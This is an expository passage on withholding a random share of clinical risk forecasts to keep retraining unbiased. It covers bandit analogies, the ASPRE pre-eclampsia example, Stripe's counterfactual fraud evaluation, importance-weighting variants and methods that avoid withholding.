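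Two simpler policies cause losses that grow at least in proportion to N. One is never to update the model. In the hospital example, this adds 50 events in the first year, 150 in the second and 250 in the third, if the original model was perfect. The total doesn't exceed that of yearly withholding until the third year, so a hospital that expects to replace its whole system within two years has little reason to start withholding.

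The other policy is to retrain on published outcomes. The proof pairs up the periods between updates. If the current model is inaccurate, it does harm now. If it is accurate, retraining on the outcomes it has changed makes the next model inaccurate. So harm occurs in at least one period of each pair, however large N is and even if nothing drifts. The theorem also covers any other method that stays slightly wrong however much data it has. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues argue that this is true of every method without withholding unless it has extra information.

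A simulation illustrates the theory with 200,000 people at each of 50 time points, whose true risks drift. It updates the model every ten points and withholds either half or all of the forecasts at the last point before each update, which is 5% or 10% of all forecasts. Withholding causes a spike in events at those points, but costs stay low the rest of the time. Costs grow steadily if the model is never updated, and rise sharply if it is retrained on outcomes that followed published forecasts. The simulation meets most of the theorem's assumptions by design, so it shows how the mechanism works but is weak evidence about real hospitals.

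### Bandits with paid observations

The same two-thirds power appears in a variant of the multi-armed bandit problem from machine learning, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several actions, called arms, and normally sees only the reward of the one it chose. In the variant studied in *Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* (Seldin et al., 2014), the learner sees a reward only if it pays a cost c, and it may pay to see the rewards of as many arms as it likes. Over T rounds, the regret of the paper's method, including the payments, grows as c^(1/3)T^(2/3), apart from a factor for the number of arms and a smaller term. The paper also proves that no method can improve on this in the worst case by more than logarithmic factors.

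The power comes from balancing two sources of loss. Suppose the learner makes one observation with probability p in each round, and each observation adds c to its loss. Over T rounds, the observations add cpT on average. With pT observations, the regret from limited information is about T/√(pT), as in the label-efficient problem described earlier. The two are equal when p = c^(−2/3)T^(−1/3), and each is then c^(1/3)T^(2/3). The best share of rounds to observe therefore falls as T^(−1/3), as does the best withholding rate under drift.

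The exponents match for different reasons, though. In the bandit problem, worst-case errors fall only as 1/√m with m observations. The hospital's cost falls faster, as 1/n, but drift keeps making its information out of date. The match is partly a coincidence, since slower drift gives a rate of N^(3/5).

When nothing drifts, losses in the two problems grow at different rates. In *Linear contextual bandits with paid observations* (Baudry, Boyer and Rebeschini, 2025), the learner sees a description of each case before it chooses, which is closer to the situation of a hospital with patient records. The learner's worst-case loss still grows as T^(2/3), but in a stable environment it grows only as the logarithm of T, because a learner that has identified the best action for each kind of case rarely needs another observation. The hospital's loss would grow as √N, because a forecast of a probability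 always has some error left to reduce. *The Price of Knowledge* reduces a related problem to collecting observations first and then committing permanently to one action. Under drift, that plan has the same weakness as never updating.

The two problems also differ in their observation costs. *A Simple and Adaptive Learning Rate for FTRL in Online Learning* (Tsuchiya and Ito, 2024) defines the goal as minimising the sum of regret and observation costs. The learner knows the cost in advance and can incur it to see the reward of any arm while playing another. A hospital can see what happens without a warning only by not giving one, and it doesn't know beforehand how much harm that will do. Finally, bandit regret compares the learner with the best fixed rule in hindsight, while Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues compare the forecaster with perfect knowledge of the current risks. A proof about one problem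 therefore doesn't carry over to the other, but the bandit results do support the general advice to observe a shrinking share of cases as the number of decisions grows.

### The pre-eclampsia score

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues apply their formula to ASPRE, the pre-eclampsia score from their earlier example, which doctors use to help decide who should take aspirin. They imagine a region with 80,000 pregnancies a year that updates the score every five years, so N = 400,000. With or without the score, doctors give aspirin to the 10% of women they judge to be at highest risk, so the score helps only by improving that judgment. Aspirin cuts a woman's risk by 63%.

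The estimate of k₁ comes from a study of how well existing guidelines identify women at risk. The 10% of women whom the guidelines rank highest include only about 20% of those who later develop the condition. Under usual care, in which that 10% take aspirin, the average risk is 2.354%. The estimated best number of pregnancies in which to withhold the forecast is 12,684, or about 3.2% of the total, with a 90% interval from 10,811 to 14,556. Women with a published score would have a risk of 2.034%.

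The difference of 0.32 percentage points means about 41 extra cases of pre-eclampsia among the withheld women over five years. The expected total is 8,177 cases, compared with about 9,400 if nobody had a score. The paper gives 2.044% as the average risk among the region's 5 million inhabitants, but 8,177 is 2.044% of the 400,000 pregnancies.

They recommend withholding forecasts late in the five years, so that the training data are as recent as possible. If the region withheld forecasts only in the final year, it would have to withhold 16% of them that year, and it would have no unaffected outcomes during the first four years to help it detect a sudden change.

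The learning curve is the weakest part of the calculation. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues did not have the original ASPRE records, so they simulated women with similar characteristics and generated the outcomes from a rescaled version of the score itself. They then measured how quickly a logistic regression, a standard statistical model, learned to predict those outcomes. This model suits the simulated data almost perfectly, but it is unlikely to suit data from real pregnancies as well.

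*ASPRE example* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2025) publishes the code and a fitted curve, k₂(n) = 0.347n^(−0.889) + 0.02025. On this curve, the score beats the guidelines after only about 190 pregnancies, which would include four or five cases of pre-eclampsia. It is hard to believe that a real model would do so well with so few cases, although the curve is an extrapolation at that sample size. If real training needed twice as many pregnancies for the same accuracy, the best number to withhold would rise by about 40%.

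The interval is probably also too narrow. The paper reports a standard error of 0.16 points for the usual-care risk, which is half the score's benefit. By the power-law formula, this uncertainty alone should make the interval extend roughly 5,000 pregnancies on either side of the estimate.

The exact number hardly matters. The published code gives a best size of 10,271, with an interval from 8,103 to 12,438, so each of the two estimates lies outside the other's interval. But on the fitted curve, withholding 12,684 forecasts instead of 10,271 adds fewer than two expected cases in five years. Withholding 5,000 or 20,000 adds about 15 to 17, and withholding 1% adds 29. Because the score reaches its break-even point so early, withholding 1% loses a much smaller share of the score's benefit in this region than in the invented hospital.

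### How far the assumptions hold

The formula assumes that the harm from an error is proportional to the error's square. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues justify this by supposing that staff respond best when the forecast is correct. Small errors in either direction then move the response only slightly away from the best one, and the harm grows with the square of the error. This is reasonable when staff respond gradually, for example by visiting a patient more often as the forecast rises.

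It fails when staff act at a threshold. Suppose, as before, that they respond fully only to forecasts above 15%, and that the hospital needs to estimate only its high-risk patients' risk. Any estimate between 15% and 27% is then as useful as the correct 21%, while one just below 15% leads to 405 extra events a year. With 1,000 withheld forecasts, 50 of them for high-risk patients, the estimate falls below 15% about one time in seven. With 4,000, it falls below 15% about one time in 50, and the expected total of extra events is at its lowest, about 27. Withholding more would make the forecast more accurate but wouldn't change what staff do. If the true risk were close to the threshold, however, the hospital would need far more data to get the decision right.

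Usual care must also stay the same however many forecasts the hospital withholds. Staff rarely see a patient without a forecast when 1% are withheld, but at 10% they see such patients every day and may develop a routine for them that differs from care on a ward with no forecaster. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues suggest assigning separate staff to patients whose forecasts are withheld, where that is ethically acceptable. They also suggest giving these patients a score based only on expert opinion, without telling staff which kind of score they are seeing. This keeps staff behaviour uniform, but the hospital would then learn the risk under care guided by expert scores, which is f(x) only if those scores add nothing to usual care.

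A finite k₁ means that enough benefit to other patients can justify withholding one person's forecast. Anyone who rejects this for the ethical reasons already described in effect sets k₁ to infinity, which makes the best n zero. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept that in such settings a service must use a less accurate score.

The hospital's ethics board could take a position in between, such as counting an event caused by withholding as four times as bad as one caused by an inaccurate forecast. That would raise k₁ to 0.02 and lower the best rate from 10% to 5%. For the best rate to be 1%, the board would have to count the event caused by withholding as a hundred times as bad, and the forecaster would then be useless.

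Finally, the hospital needs to estimate the learning curve before it has collected the data. It can estimate how prediction error falls with more data by training models on samples of different sizes from its old, unaffected records. Estimating how that error affects the number of events is harder, because nobody has seen how staff respond to worse forecasts. Deliberately giving some patients poor scores would show this, but Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues call that ethically tenuous and suggest expert opinion as one alternative.

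Their software can then compute the best n by either of two methods. One assumes a power law, and the other allows more irregular curves. The choice matters for complex models, whose errors sometimes rise for a while as data are added. *comparison of algorithms*, a worked example by the same team, includes a curve with such a hump and notes that there may then not be a single best size. In simulations with this curve, the power-law method settled on a size between two low-cost sizes, where the cost was far higher than at either. The team advises using both methods when in doubt and trusting the more flexible one if they disagree.

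### Erring high or low

With a 1/n learning curve, withholding r times the best number of forecasts multiplies the total harm by about (r + 1/r)/2. Withholding twice or half the best number raises it by about a quarter, while being off by a factor of ten makes it about five times as high. The best n is proportional to the square root of A/k₁, so a fourfold error in estimating the learning curve or the harm of withholding changes it only by a factor of two. The hospital therefore needs only rough estimates of both.

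Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues advise erring toward withholding too many forecasts, because the loss grows at most linearly as n rises above its best value and can grow much faster as n falls below it. In the hospital, withholding 5,000 forecasts too many adds about 8 events a year, compared with 25 for withholding 5,000 too few.

Uncertainty about the learning curve strengthens their case. Suppose the hospital has to choose between rates of 5% and 20%, and either would result in a loss of 120 events if its estimate of 5/n is correct. If the model learns four times more slowly than estimated, the loss is 405 events at 5% and 180 at 20%. If it learns four times faster, the losses are 49 and 105. The higher rate therefore saves 225 events if learning is slow, and loses an extra 56 if it is fast.

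But the two rates harm different people. Withholding causes 25 of the 120 events at 5%, and 100 at 20%. Someone who thinks it worse to harm patients by deliberately hiding a warning than by giving an imperfect one has good reason to prefer the lower rate. The hospital can also limit the damage from too little data by keeping the old model unless the new one performs better on withheld cases. If the old model is usable, the hospital could sensibly start at about 5%, measure the learning curve on its own withheld cases, and raise the rate only if the new model is still improving quickly.

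## Withholding some forecasts more often than others

A hospital can withhold forecasts at different rates for different patients. For the same 5 extra events a year, the invented hospital could withhold 1.8% of its low-risk forecasts and 0.8% of its high-risk ones, instead of 1% of both. This would reduce the variance of its estimated average risk by about 13%. The gain is modest, and unequal rates add a new danger, because a hospital that withholds too few forecasts for high-risk patients learns almost nothing about them.

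### Why the weights work

Let p(x) be the probability of withholding the forecast for a patient with features x. Let I be 1 if the hospital withholds that forecast and 0 if not, and let Y be 1 if the event happens. Each withheld outcome gets the importance weight 1/p(x), so the patient contributes I·Y/p(x) to the total, and a published case contributes nothing. For patients of kind x, the average contribution is

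p(x) × f(x)/p(x) = f(x).

The rate cancels, so the average over all patients is the average risk without a forecast, whatever rates the hospital chose. This holds as long as no rate is zero and the draw depends on nothing about the patient except x.

Weights matter less for training a model than for estimating averages. Among patients with the same x, those whose forecasts are withheld are a representative sample whatever the withholding rate, so a model flexible enough to fit every kind of patient can learn f(x) without weights. If the model is too simple to do that, the weights determine which patients' risks it estimates accurately.

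### How Stripe let suspected fraud through

The payments company Stripe used such weights in the 2010s. Its fraud model scored each payment and blocked those with high scores, so Stripe couldn't find out whether a blocked payment had really been fraudulent. To address this, Stripe let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked and gave each of them a weight of 20. Manapat explained this method in *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk that InfoQ posted in 2018, and the abstract of a 2015 version outlines it.

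Manapat illustrated this with made-up figures. Of a million payments, 100,000 score above 50, the blocking threshold. Stripe lets 5,000 of these through, and 4,000 of them are fraudulent, so blocking all 100,000 would have stopped about 80,000 frauds. Another 10,000 frauds score below 50. The model's recall, the share of all fraud that it catches, is 80,000/90,000, or 0.89. Manapat suggests estimating the standard error by bootstrapping, repeating the calculation on many random samples of the records, drawn with replacement. For these figures it is only about 0.002.

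Stripe then replaced the flat 5% with a probability that fell as the score rose. A payment with a score of 100 is almost certainly fraudulent, so letting it through costs money and teaches little, whereas near 50 the model is unsure. Manapat worked through an example with four observed payments:

| Score | Probability of going through | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 1 | legitimate |
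| 45 | 1 | 1 | fraud |
| between 50 and 62 | 0.25 | 4 | legitimate |
| 65 | 0.20 | 5 | fraud |

A payment with a score of 55 had a 30% chance of going through but stayed blocked, so it has no outcome and is excluded from the calculation. Blocking scores above 50 catches 5 of the 6 units of fraud, a recall of 0.83. Of the 9 units blocked, 5 are fraud, a precision of 0.56. Stripe can use the same rows to test thresholds it never applied. Blocking scores above 62 would raise the precision to 1 and leave the recall at 0.83.

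Four payments are far too few to estimate the recall reliably. The recall is 0 in about a quarter of bootstrap resamples, because the payment with weight 5 is missing, and 1 in another quarter. The standard error is about 0.4.

Stripe's problem was easier than the hospital's in one respect. Stripe withheld blocks, and it never interfered with low-scoring payments, so it could use all of their outcomes with a weight of 1. The hospital's forecasts may influence the care of any patient who has one, including those at low risk. Stripe's problem was harder in another respect, because a blocked payment has no outcome at all, while a patient with a published forecast still has an outcome, though the forecast may have altered it.

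Manapat also warned that each draw must cover an independent event. A fraudster may try the same card ten times in a row, so Stripe needed to allow or block the whole checkout session. A hospital that recalculates a patient's risk every few hours should likewise make one draw for the whole stay.

### The best rates for a fixed amount of harm

Suppose the hospital estimates the risk in each group separately and averages the results in proportion to the groups' sizes. Apart from a small term that the rates don't affect, the variance of its estimate is

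(1/N) × the average of f(x)(1 − f(x))/p(x).

The expected harm is N times the average of p(x)h(x), where h(x) is again the harm of withholding one forecast. If the hospital fixes the total harm, it gets the smallest variance when one more unit of harm would improve the estimate equally in every group. Raising p(x) slightly reduces the variance in proportion to f(x)(1 − f(x))/p(x)² and adds harm in proportion to h(x). The ratio of the two has to be the same everywhere, which gives

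p(x) proportional to √( f(x)(1 − f(x)) / h(x) ).

Survey statisticians have long used a version of this rule. With equal costs, the best sampling rate is proportional to the standard deviation of the outcome, as *Asymptotic Efficiency Bounds for a Class of Experimental Designs* (2022) derives. *Fine Stratification of Survey Experiments* (2021) allows the cost to differ from case to case, and *Semiparametric Efficient Inference under Non-Informative Complex Survey Designs* (2026) includes a cost-weighted budget of the same kind. Their costs are those of collecting data. The hospital's cost is harm, and this reverses the advice about whom to sample most:

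| | Uniform rate | Best rates for 5 extra events | Best rates for 1,000 withheld forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk rate | 1% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| High-risk rate | 1% | 0.8% | 3.5% |
| Forecasts withheld a year | 1,000 | 1,742 | 1,000 |
| Extra events a year | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| Standard error of average risk | 0.42 points | 0.39 points | 0.36 points |

A hospital that counted only the number of withheld forecasts would choose the option in the last column, which triples the harm to 15 events. Withholding 3% of all forecasts would be much better, because it causes the same number of events and reduces the standard error to 0.24 points.

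Varying the rate gains little over a uniform rate because withholding does the most harm to the patients whose outcomes vary most. If events were rare and warnings prevented the same fraction of them in every group, the best withholding rates would be nearly equal. In the hospital, warnings prevent a tenth of low-risk events and almost two-fifths of high-risk ones, so the best rates do differ, but only by a factor of 2.2.

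The gain is larger when some patients barely benefit from warnings. If a warning lowered a low-risk patient's risk by 0.01 points instead of 0.1, the hospital could withhold about 6% of low-risk forecasts. The variance of its estimate would then be 38% lower than if it withheld all forecasts at a uniform rate that caused the same harm.

When every case costs the same, the gain from varying the sampling rate depends only on how much the outcomes' standard deviation varies from case to case. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Adaptive Sampling of Costly Outcomes in Randomized Clinical Trials* that the best rates need a fraction 1/(1 + κ²) of the outcomes that uniform sampling needs, where κ is the standard deviation's coefficient of variation (its own spread divided by its mean). When κ is 0.5, which means fairly large differences between patients, the best rates save only a fifth of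 the outcomes.

These rates are also best only for estimating the average risk. A hospital that mainly wants to know whether its high-risk patients still have a 21% risk needs about 200 withheld high-risk cases. At a withholding rate of 0.8%, collecting them would take almost five years instead of four. If the hospital used its whole harm budget on high-risk patients, it could withhold 1.2% of their forecasts and finish in a little over three years, but it would learn nothing about other patients.

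The formula also relies on an estimate of h(x), which may be wrong. If the true harm to low-risk patients is 0.3 points instead of 0.1, the formula's rates would cause 8.4 extra events a year. A uniform rate causing the same harm would then give a slightly more precise estimate.

Li, Zrnic and Candès (2025), in *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference*, found a similar reversal in survey data. Choosing whom to survey according to a poorly trained model's uncertainty gave less precise results than choosing people uniformly. Their remedy is to mix the case-dependent rates with a uniform one, relying more on the uniform rate when the uncertainty estimates are poor. Setting each rate halfway between the two would still give the hospital 10% lower variance than a uniform rate if its estimates of harm are right, and about the same variance if low-risk harm is really 0.3 points.

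### When one patient outweighs thousands

Suppose the hospital's board cuts the withholding rate for high-risk patients to 0.02%, or one patient a year, to protect them almost completely. It uses the rest of the harm budget on low-risk patients, whose rate rises to 5.2%. The hospital now withholds about 4,900 low-risk forecasts with a weight of 19 each, and one high-risk forecast with a weight of 5,000. The estimated average risk is about 6% if the high-risk patient has the event and just under 1% if not. The true average risk is 2%, and no single year can produce an estimate close to it.

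The effective sample size gives warning of this. For unequal weights w it is

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which equals the number of cases when all the weights are the same. Here it is about 370, so the 4,900 cases are worth fewer than 400 equally weighted ones.

*Rethinking the Effective Sample Size* (Elvira, Martino and Robert, 2018) shows that the effective sample size is a rough measure, because it depends only on the weights of the observed cases and ignores their outcomes. In about 37% of years, the hospital would happen to withhold no high-risk forecasts. The remaining weights would be equal, and the effective sample size would be high, at 4,900, even though the sickest patients were missing from the data.

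Ignoring outcomes can mislead in milder cases too. The best rates, 1.8% and 0.8%, give an effective sample size of about 1,690, compared with 1,000 at a uniform 1%. This suggests a 41% fall in variance, but the true fall is 13% because the additional cases are low-risk and carry little information.

Effective sample size still has some practical value. In *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, Li (2026) compared estimates from reweighted records with known or separately estimated answers, across several datasets and ways of collecting the records. A low value identified the risky ways of collecting records fairly well. But within a single set of records, which is all a hospital has, it was a weak guide to which estimates to trust.

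Stripe had the same problem when it tracked its precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. Manapat explained that the curves jumped around because of payments with scores near 100, of which Stripe might let through one in 10,000. Each one it let through had a weight of 10,000, so it moved the figures when it entered the window and again when it left.

### Clipping and self-normalising

Clipping puts a ceiling on the weights. If the hospital with the 0.02% rate clips at 500, its single high-risk patient can no longer shift the estimate by 5 points, and the typical error in one year falls from 2.3 points to 1.0. But high-risk patients now count for a tenth of what they should, so the estimate centres on 1.06% when the truth is 2%. More data won't correct this, and after about six years of pooled data the unclipped estimate is more accurate. *Doubly Robust Functional Representation Learning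 for Longitudinal Causal Inference with Irregular Histories* (2026) makes the general point that clipping is harmless in large samples only if the ceiling rises as the data accumulate.

Clipping also helps only when the weights are unequal. In Li's benchmark, it made no difference while weights stayed below 50, but it reduced the typical error by about a fifth when some weights reached 200. If the hospital withholds forecasts at a uniform 1% rate, all of its weights are 100 and clipping would not help.

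*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012), apparently the work on advertising that inspired Stripe's method, drops cases above the ceiling and then calculates how much they could change the result. For the hospital, the high-risk patients are 5% of the total and their unknown risk lies between 0 and 100%, so the average risk lies between 0.95% and 5.95%. That range is too wide to be a useful estimate, but it accurately reflects the uncertainty. The hospital should withhold different forecasts if the dropped cases make the range wide, and needs more data of the same kind if the error bars on the remaining cases are wide.

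The same work describes an experiment on 22 million pages of Bing search results, in which the search engine randomly varied the thresholds that advertisements had to pass to appear in a prominent place. Reweighting the records accurately predicted the outcome of a separate test with thresholds about 18% lower. The predictions became much more uncertain outside the range the experiment had covered.

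Self-normalising divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of by the number of patients. This helps most when the outcome is common. Suppose the hospital estimates the share of its 100,000 patients who avoid the event, which is 98%. At a uniform 1%, it expects to withhold 1,000 forecasts but might withhold 1,050. Multiplying each event-free case by 100 could then give more than 100,000 event-free patients. The standard error of this estimate is 3.1 percentage points, and dividing by the sum of the weights reduces it to 0.44.

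Self-normalising helps only slightly when the event is rare. At the 0.02% rate, it lowers the standard error only from 2.30 points to 2.25, because most of the error comes from whether the one heavily weighted patient has the event. The bias is also small, about 0.05 points, and is inversely proportional to the sample size. *Efficient estimation of weighted treatment effects under two-phase sampling* (2025) removes most of such a bias with a jackknife, which repeats the calculation leaving out one part of the data at a time and extrapolates from the differences.

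Recent work on weights mostly makes the same exchange of bias for variance:

- *Adaptive Doubly Robust Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Diverse User Behavior* (2026) reports a case with extreme weights in which self-normalising cut the variance from 314 to 6.5 and raised the squared bias from 1 to 4.
- *Log-Sum-Exponential Estimator for Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2025) replaces the ordinary average with one that mutes very large values. The variance stayed low, but in one experiment the bias stopped falling after about 1,000 samples.
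- *Doubly Robust Estimation with Stabilized Weights for Binary Proximal Outcomes* (2025) deals with health trials that randomise the same person again and again, so that the weights multiply. It puts a typical probability in the numerator in place of 1 and truncates what remains.

Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, found a way to improve on self-normalising without adding bias of a larger order. The analyst picks a baseline β and calculates

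β + (1/N) Σ w(Y − β),

where w is 1/p(x) for a withheld case and 0 for a published one. Any β fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Jeunen and Gupta prove that self-normalising is equivalent, in large samples, to setting β to the average being estimated, and that a different β usually has a lower variance. For the hospital with the 0.02% rate, the best β is about 20%, close to the high-risk patients' own risk, and the standard error falls to 2.1 points. That is better than 2.25, but still larger than the 2% risk itself. No treatment of the weights makes up for having observed only one high-risk patient.

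### Never withholding in the gravest cases

A board might go further and set the withholding rate to zero for the gravest cases, which has the same effect on the data as an emergency override triggered by a high forecast. The hospital then loses overlap, the condition that every kind of case has some chance of being observed. Weights can't restore it, because there are no outcomes to weight. A model trained on the remaining cases has to extrapolate from healthier patients to the sickest, for whom errors do the most harm.

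An alternative to trusting the extrapolation is to put limits on it. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) assumes a limit on how fast the true outcome can change with x, and derives upper and lower bounds for unobserved cases. Suppose the hospital's forecasts varied smoothly, and it never withheld one above 20%. Suppose also that patients with a forecast of 19% turn out to have a 19% risk, and experts agree that the true risk changes by at most 2 points for each point of the forecast. A patient with a forecast of 25% could then have any risk from 7% to 31%. This range widens as the forecast rises, so the hospital can't use it to determine whether its highest forecasts are double the true risk.

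A tiny withholding rate is hardly better than zero. At 0.1%, the hospital would withhold five high-risk forecasts a year and cause 0.4 extra events. Overlap would technically exist, but collecting 200 cases would take 40 years. Research on tie-breaker designs describes the same conflict between learning and immediate benefit. These designs treat everyone above one score, no one below a lower score, and a random selection of people in between. *A general characterization of optimal tie-breaker designs* (2022) reports that, when half the people get the treatment and the scores are symmetrical, widening the random band always improves the statistical estimates and always reduces the immediate benefit.

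The board must therefore either withhold enough high-risk forecasts to learn from them or admit that it can't check those forecasts this way. The second option is reasonable for a warning that clearly saves lives, but it would then be a mistake to report the model's accuracy on the other patients as if it covered everyone.

### Changing the rates and recording them

The hospital can revise its rates as it learns. Wang and colleagues prove that the weighted estimate stays unbiased however often the rates change, as long as each rate is set before the draw that uses it and depends only on what was already known. A poor model for setting the rates makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

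One study considered trials in which everyone gets routine tests but the main outcome is expensive to measure. In one example with 1,000 participants, researchers first measure the outcome for 150 chosen at random and use the results to learn whose outcomes are hard to predict. They then measure about 250 of the remaining 850, with probabilities that might be 20% for a predictable participant and 80% for an unpredictable one. In simulations, this method needed 10% to 26% fewer outcomes than simple random sampling for the same precision. Revising the probabilities a second time helped noticeably in one of three settings and hardly at all in the other two.

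The hospital has less to gain from revising its withholding rates, because after a year it has seen only about 20 events, and it learns about h(x) even more slowly. It may still have to change the rates for ethical reasons, and then it needs the weights. Suppose the board halves the withholding rate for high-risk patients whenever the first year's event rate is above 21%. First years with high event rates are then followed by second years with fewer withheld forecasts, so they count for more in the pooled data, and the plain two-year average comes out at about 21.4%. Weighting each case by its own withholding rate removes this bias.

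All of this depends on recording p(x) for every forecast, published or withheld, at the moment of the draw. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports that software teams often get this wrong. On Microsoft's MSN news site, editors sometimes locked in a story after the algorithm had chosen another. Typical systems then record the editors' story with the probability of the algorithm's choice, which makes the weight wrong. Features can also change between decision and training if the record only points to a database that another program keeps updating. The paper's system therefore stores the features, the action and its probability together at the time of the decision, and adds the outcome later. A hospital should also record whether anyone opened a withheld forecast.

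Estimating lost withholding probabilities afterwards is a poor substitute for recording them. In Li's benchmark, simple weighted estimates were off by more than 10% in about 6% of settings when the exact probabilities were known, and in 37% to 63% when a model estimated them. Li considers these hard cases because the true probabilities followed a complicated rule.

A missing record can mislead an analyst. With rates of 1.8% and 0.8%, the hospital expects about 25.6 events among 1,742 withheld cases. An analyst who knew only the overall rate would weight every case equally and estimate an average risk of 1.47%. That is slightly below the 1.5% among patients with published forecasts, so the analyst would wrongly conclude that the warnings do nothing.

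## What can be learned without withholding anything

If the target is the risk without a forecast, standard importance weighting gives every published outcome a weight of zero. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (2021) sets out the general formula, in which a case's weight is the probability of the action taken under the rule being studied, divided by its probability under the rule that produced the data. Here the rule being studied is "never show a forecast", so the probability of publishing under it is zero. At p = 1%, a published case has a weight of 0/0.99 = 0, while a withheld case keeps its weight of 1/0.01 = 100.

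If the hospital withholds nothing, all its weights are zero, so it estimates zero events a year whatever happens to its patients. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (2020) proves that the bias of such an estimate equals the expected result of the actions missing from the data, here all 2,000 events. *Counterfactual Learning with General Data-generating Policies* (2022) notes that more such records don't help because they contain no information about actions that nobody took.

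Outcomes that follow published forecasts are useful only with a further assumption. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) gives an example from web search, where a site always shows three items in the same order and so has no data on the other five orders. Its remedy is to weight by what users click instead of by what the site shows, which works only if the order affects the outcome through clicks.

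The hospital can choose among several assumptions. Withholding 1% of forecasts gives it 50 high-risk cases a year, enough to estimate their 21% risk with a standard error of 5.8 percentage points. Every method below can give a smaller standard error by using thousands of published outcomes, but each can also be badly wrong without any sign of it in the published data.

### Patients whose warnings nobody acted on

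If nobody acts on a published warning, the outcome may be the same as if the warning had been withheld. The hospital could keep only the published cases in which staff did not act, and weight each one by the inverse of the probability that staff do not act on a warning about such a patient.

Suppose staff make a monitoring visit only in response to a warning, and they visit 80% of high-risk patients. Of the 1,000 who get no visit, 210 have the event. Weighting each of these patients by 5 gives the correct total of 1,050 events for all 5,000 high-risk patients. The standard error of the estimated event rate is 1.3 percentage points, and the variance is a twentieth of what it would be from withholding 1% of forecasts.

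For this to work, staff must record every reaction, and every kind of patient must have some chance of no reaction (overlap). Among patients with the same recorded features, the decision to react must also be unrelated to how the patient would have fared without a reaction.

Hidden reasons for a decision are common. Suppose half of the high-risk patients look ill and half look well, and doctors visit 95% of the first group and 65% of the second. They still visit 80% of high-risk patients overall.

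| High-risk patients | Number | Risk without a visit | Patients not visited | Events among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look ill | 2,500 | 30% | 125 | 37.5 |
| Look well | 2,500 | 12% | 875 | 105 |
| All | 5,000 | 21% | 1,000 | 142.5 |

The hospital now estimates a risk of 14.3%, with a margin of about 2 points, which wrongly rules out the true risk of 21%. More data would narrow the margin without correcting the estimate. If doctors recorded how ill each patient looked, the hospital could correct the estimate by using weights of 20 and 2.9. But the standard error would rise to 2.1 points, because the estimate would depend heavily on 125 patients.

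As warnings improve, staff act on more of them, which reduces overlap. If staff act on 99% of high-risk warnings, only 50 high-risk patients a year are left untreated for comparison. Withholding 1% of those warnings would give the hospital the same number of patients, but selected at random rather than by doctors. The method has the most data on low-risk patients, because staff mostly ignore their warnings, but it matters least for these patients.

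In *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms*, Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2022) doubt that a hospital could estimate the weights, because doctors' trust in a model changes as they use it. They instead compare forecasts with outcomes among untreated patients who have the same score. This can detect a loss of accuracy if there are no hidden reasons for treatment, or if their effect stays constant over time. In the example, the estimate is always 6.75 points too low, so if the true risk rose from 21% to 25%, the estimate would also rise by 4 points. The hospital would learn that its model was out of date, but not what the true risk was.

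This would become unreliable if doctors grew to trust the forecasts more. If they came to visit 99% of the patients who look ill and 61% of those who look well, the estimate would fall to 12.5% even though no patient's underlying risk had changed. Feng and colleagues also applied their method to a calculator that predicts nausea and vomiting after surgery. When they left the model fixed, the method raised an alarm during the Covid-19 pandemic, while a continually retrained version of the model stayed accurate.

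Even perfect reweighting of untreated patients can give the wrong risk for usual care, because some patients would be treated without a forecast. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues point out that some women would get aspirin without any pre-eclampsia score. Suppose doctors give a drug to 80% of high-risk patients when they see a forecast and to 30% when they don't. If forecasts work only through the drug, and its effect is the same for all these patients, their risk must be 25.9% without it and 9.7% with it. Reweighting the untreated patients gives 25.9%, but the risk when forecasts are withheld is 21%. To correct for the difference, the hospital has to know how often doctors would have used the drug anyway.

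Some hospitals may have a natural holdout set, such as the patients of doctors who never look at the score. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues accept these patients as a substitute if the patients and their doctors' habits are both typical. This avoids the problem with the drug, since these patients actually get care without a forecast. But doctors who ignore a score may well differ from their colleagues in other ways.

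### Subtracting the effect of the warning

A more direct approach is to estimate how much the warnings lower the risk and add that amount back. But the outcomes that follow published forecasts are not enough to estimate that amount. If 12.9% of high-risk patients have the event after a published forecast of 21%, the warnings may have lowered their risk from 21%, or from 30%, or not at all.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues show that the risk without a forecast stays unknown even if the hospital knows a good deal about how useful forecasts are. Suppose it knows k₁, the number of events per patient that perfect forecasts would prevent, and knows that errors cost events in proportion to their square, at a rate c. Then

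c × average of (f(x) − q(x))² = k₁ − average of (f(x) − g(x)),

where q(x) is the published forecast. The left side is the benefit lost through errors, and the right side is the possible benefit minus the actual benefit. This is a single equation for the whole population, while f has a separate value for every kind of patient.

At least two accounts fit the hospital's records. In one, the forecasts are right and prevent all 500 of the events that forecasts could prevent. In the other, the high-risk patients' true risk is 12.9%, so the forecast of 21% is wrong, and the warnings prevent only 95 events, all among low-risk patients. If an error of 8.1 points for the high-risk patients means 405 fewer events are prevented, both accounts satisfy the equation exactly. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues construct a family of such alternatives.

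If no forecasts are withheld, the missing information has to come from elsewhere. In *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) treat the introduction of a forecaster as a shift from a setting without it to a setting with it. They derive conditions under which data from both settings are enough to determine the risk in the setting without the forecaster. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review, criticizes such methods for relying on observational data, in which hidden causes may distort the results.

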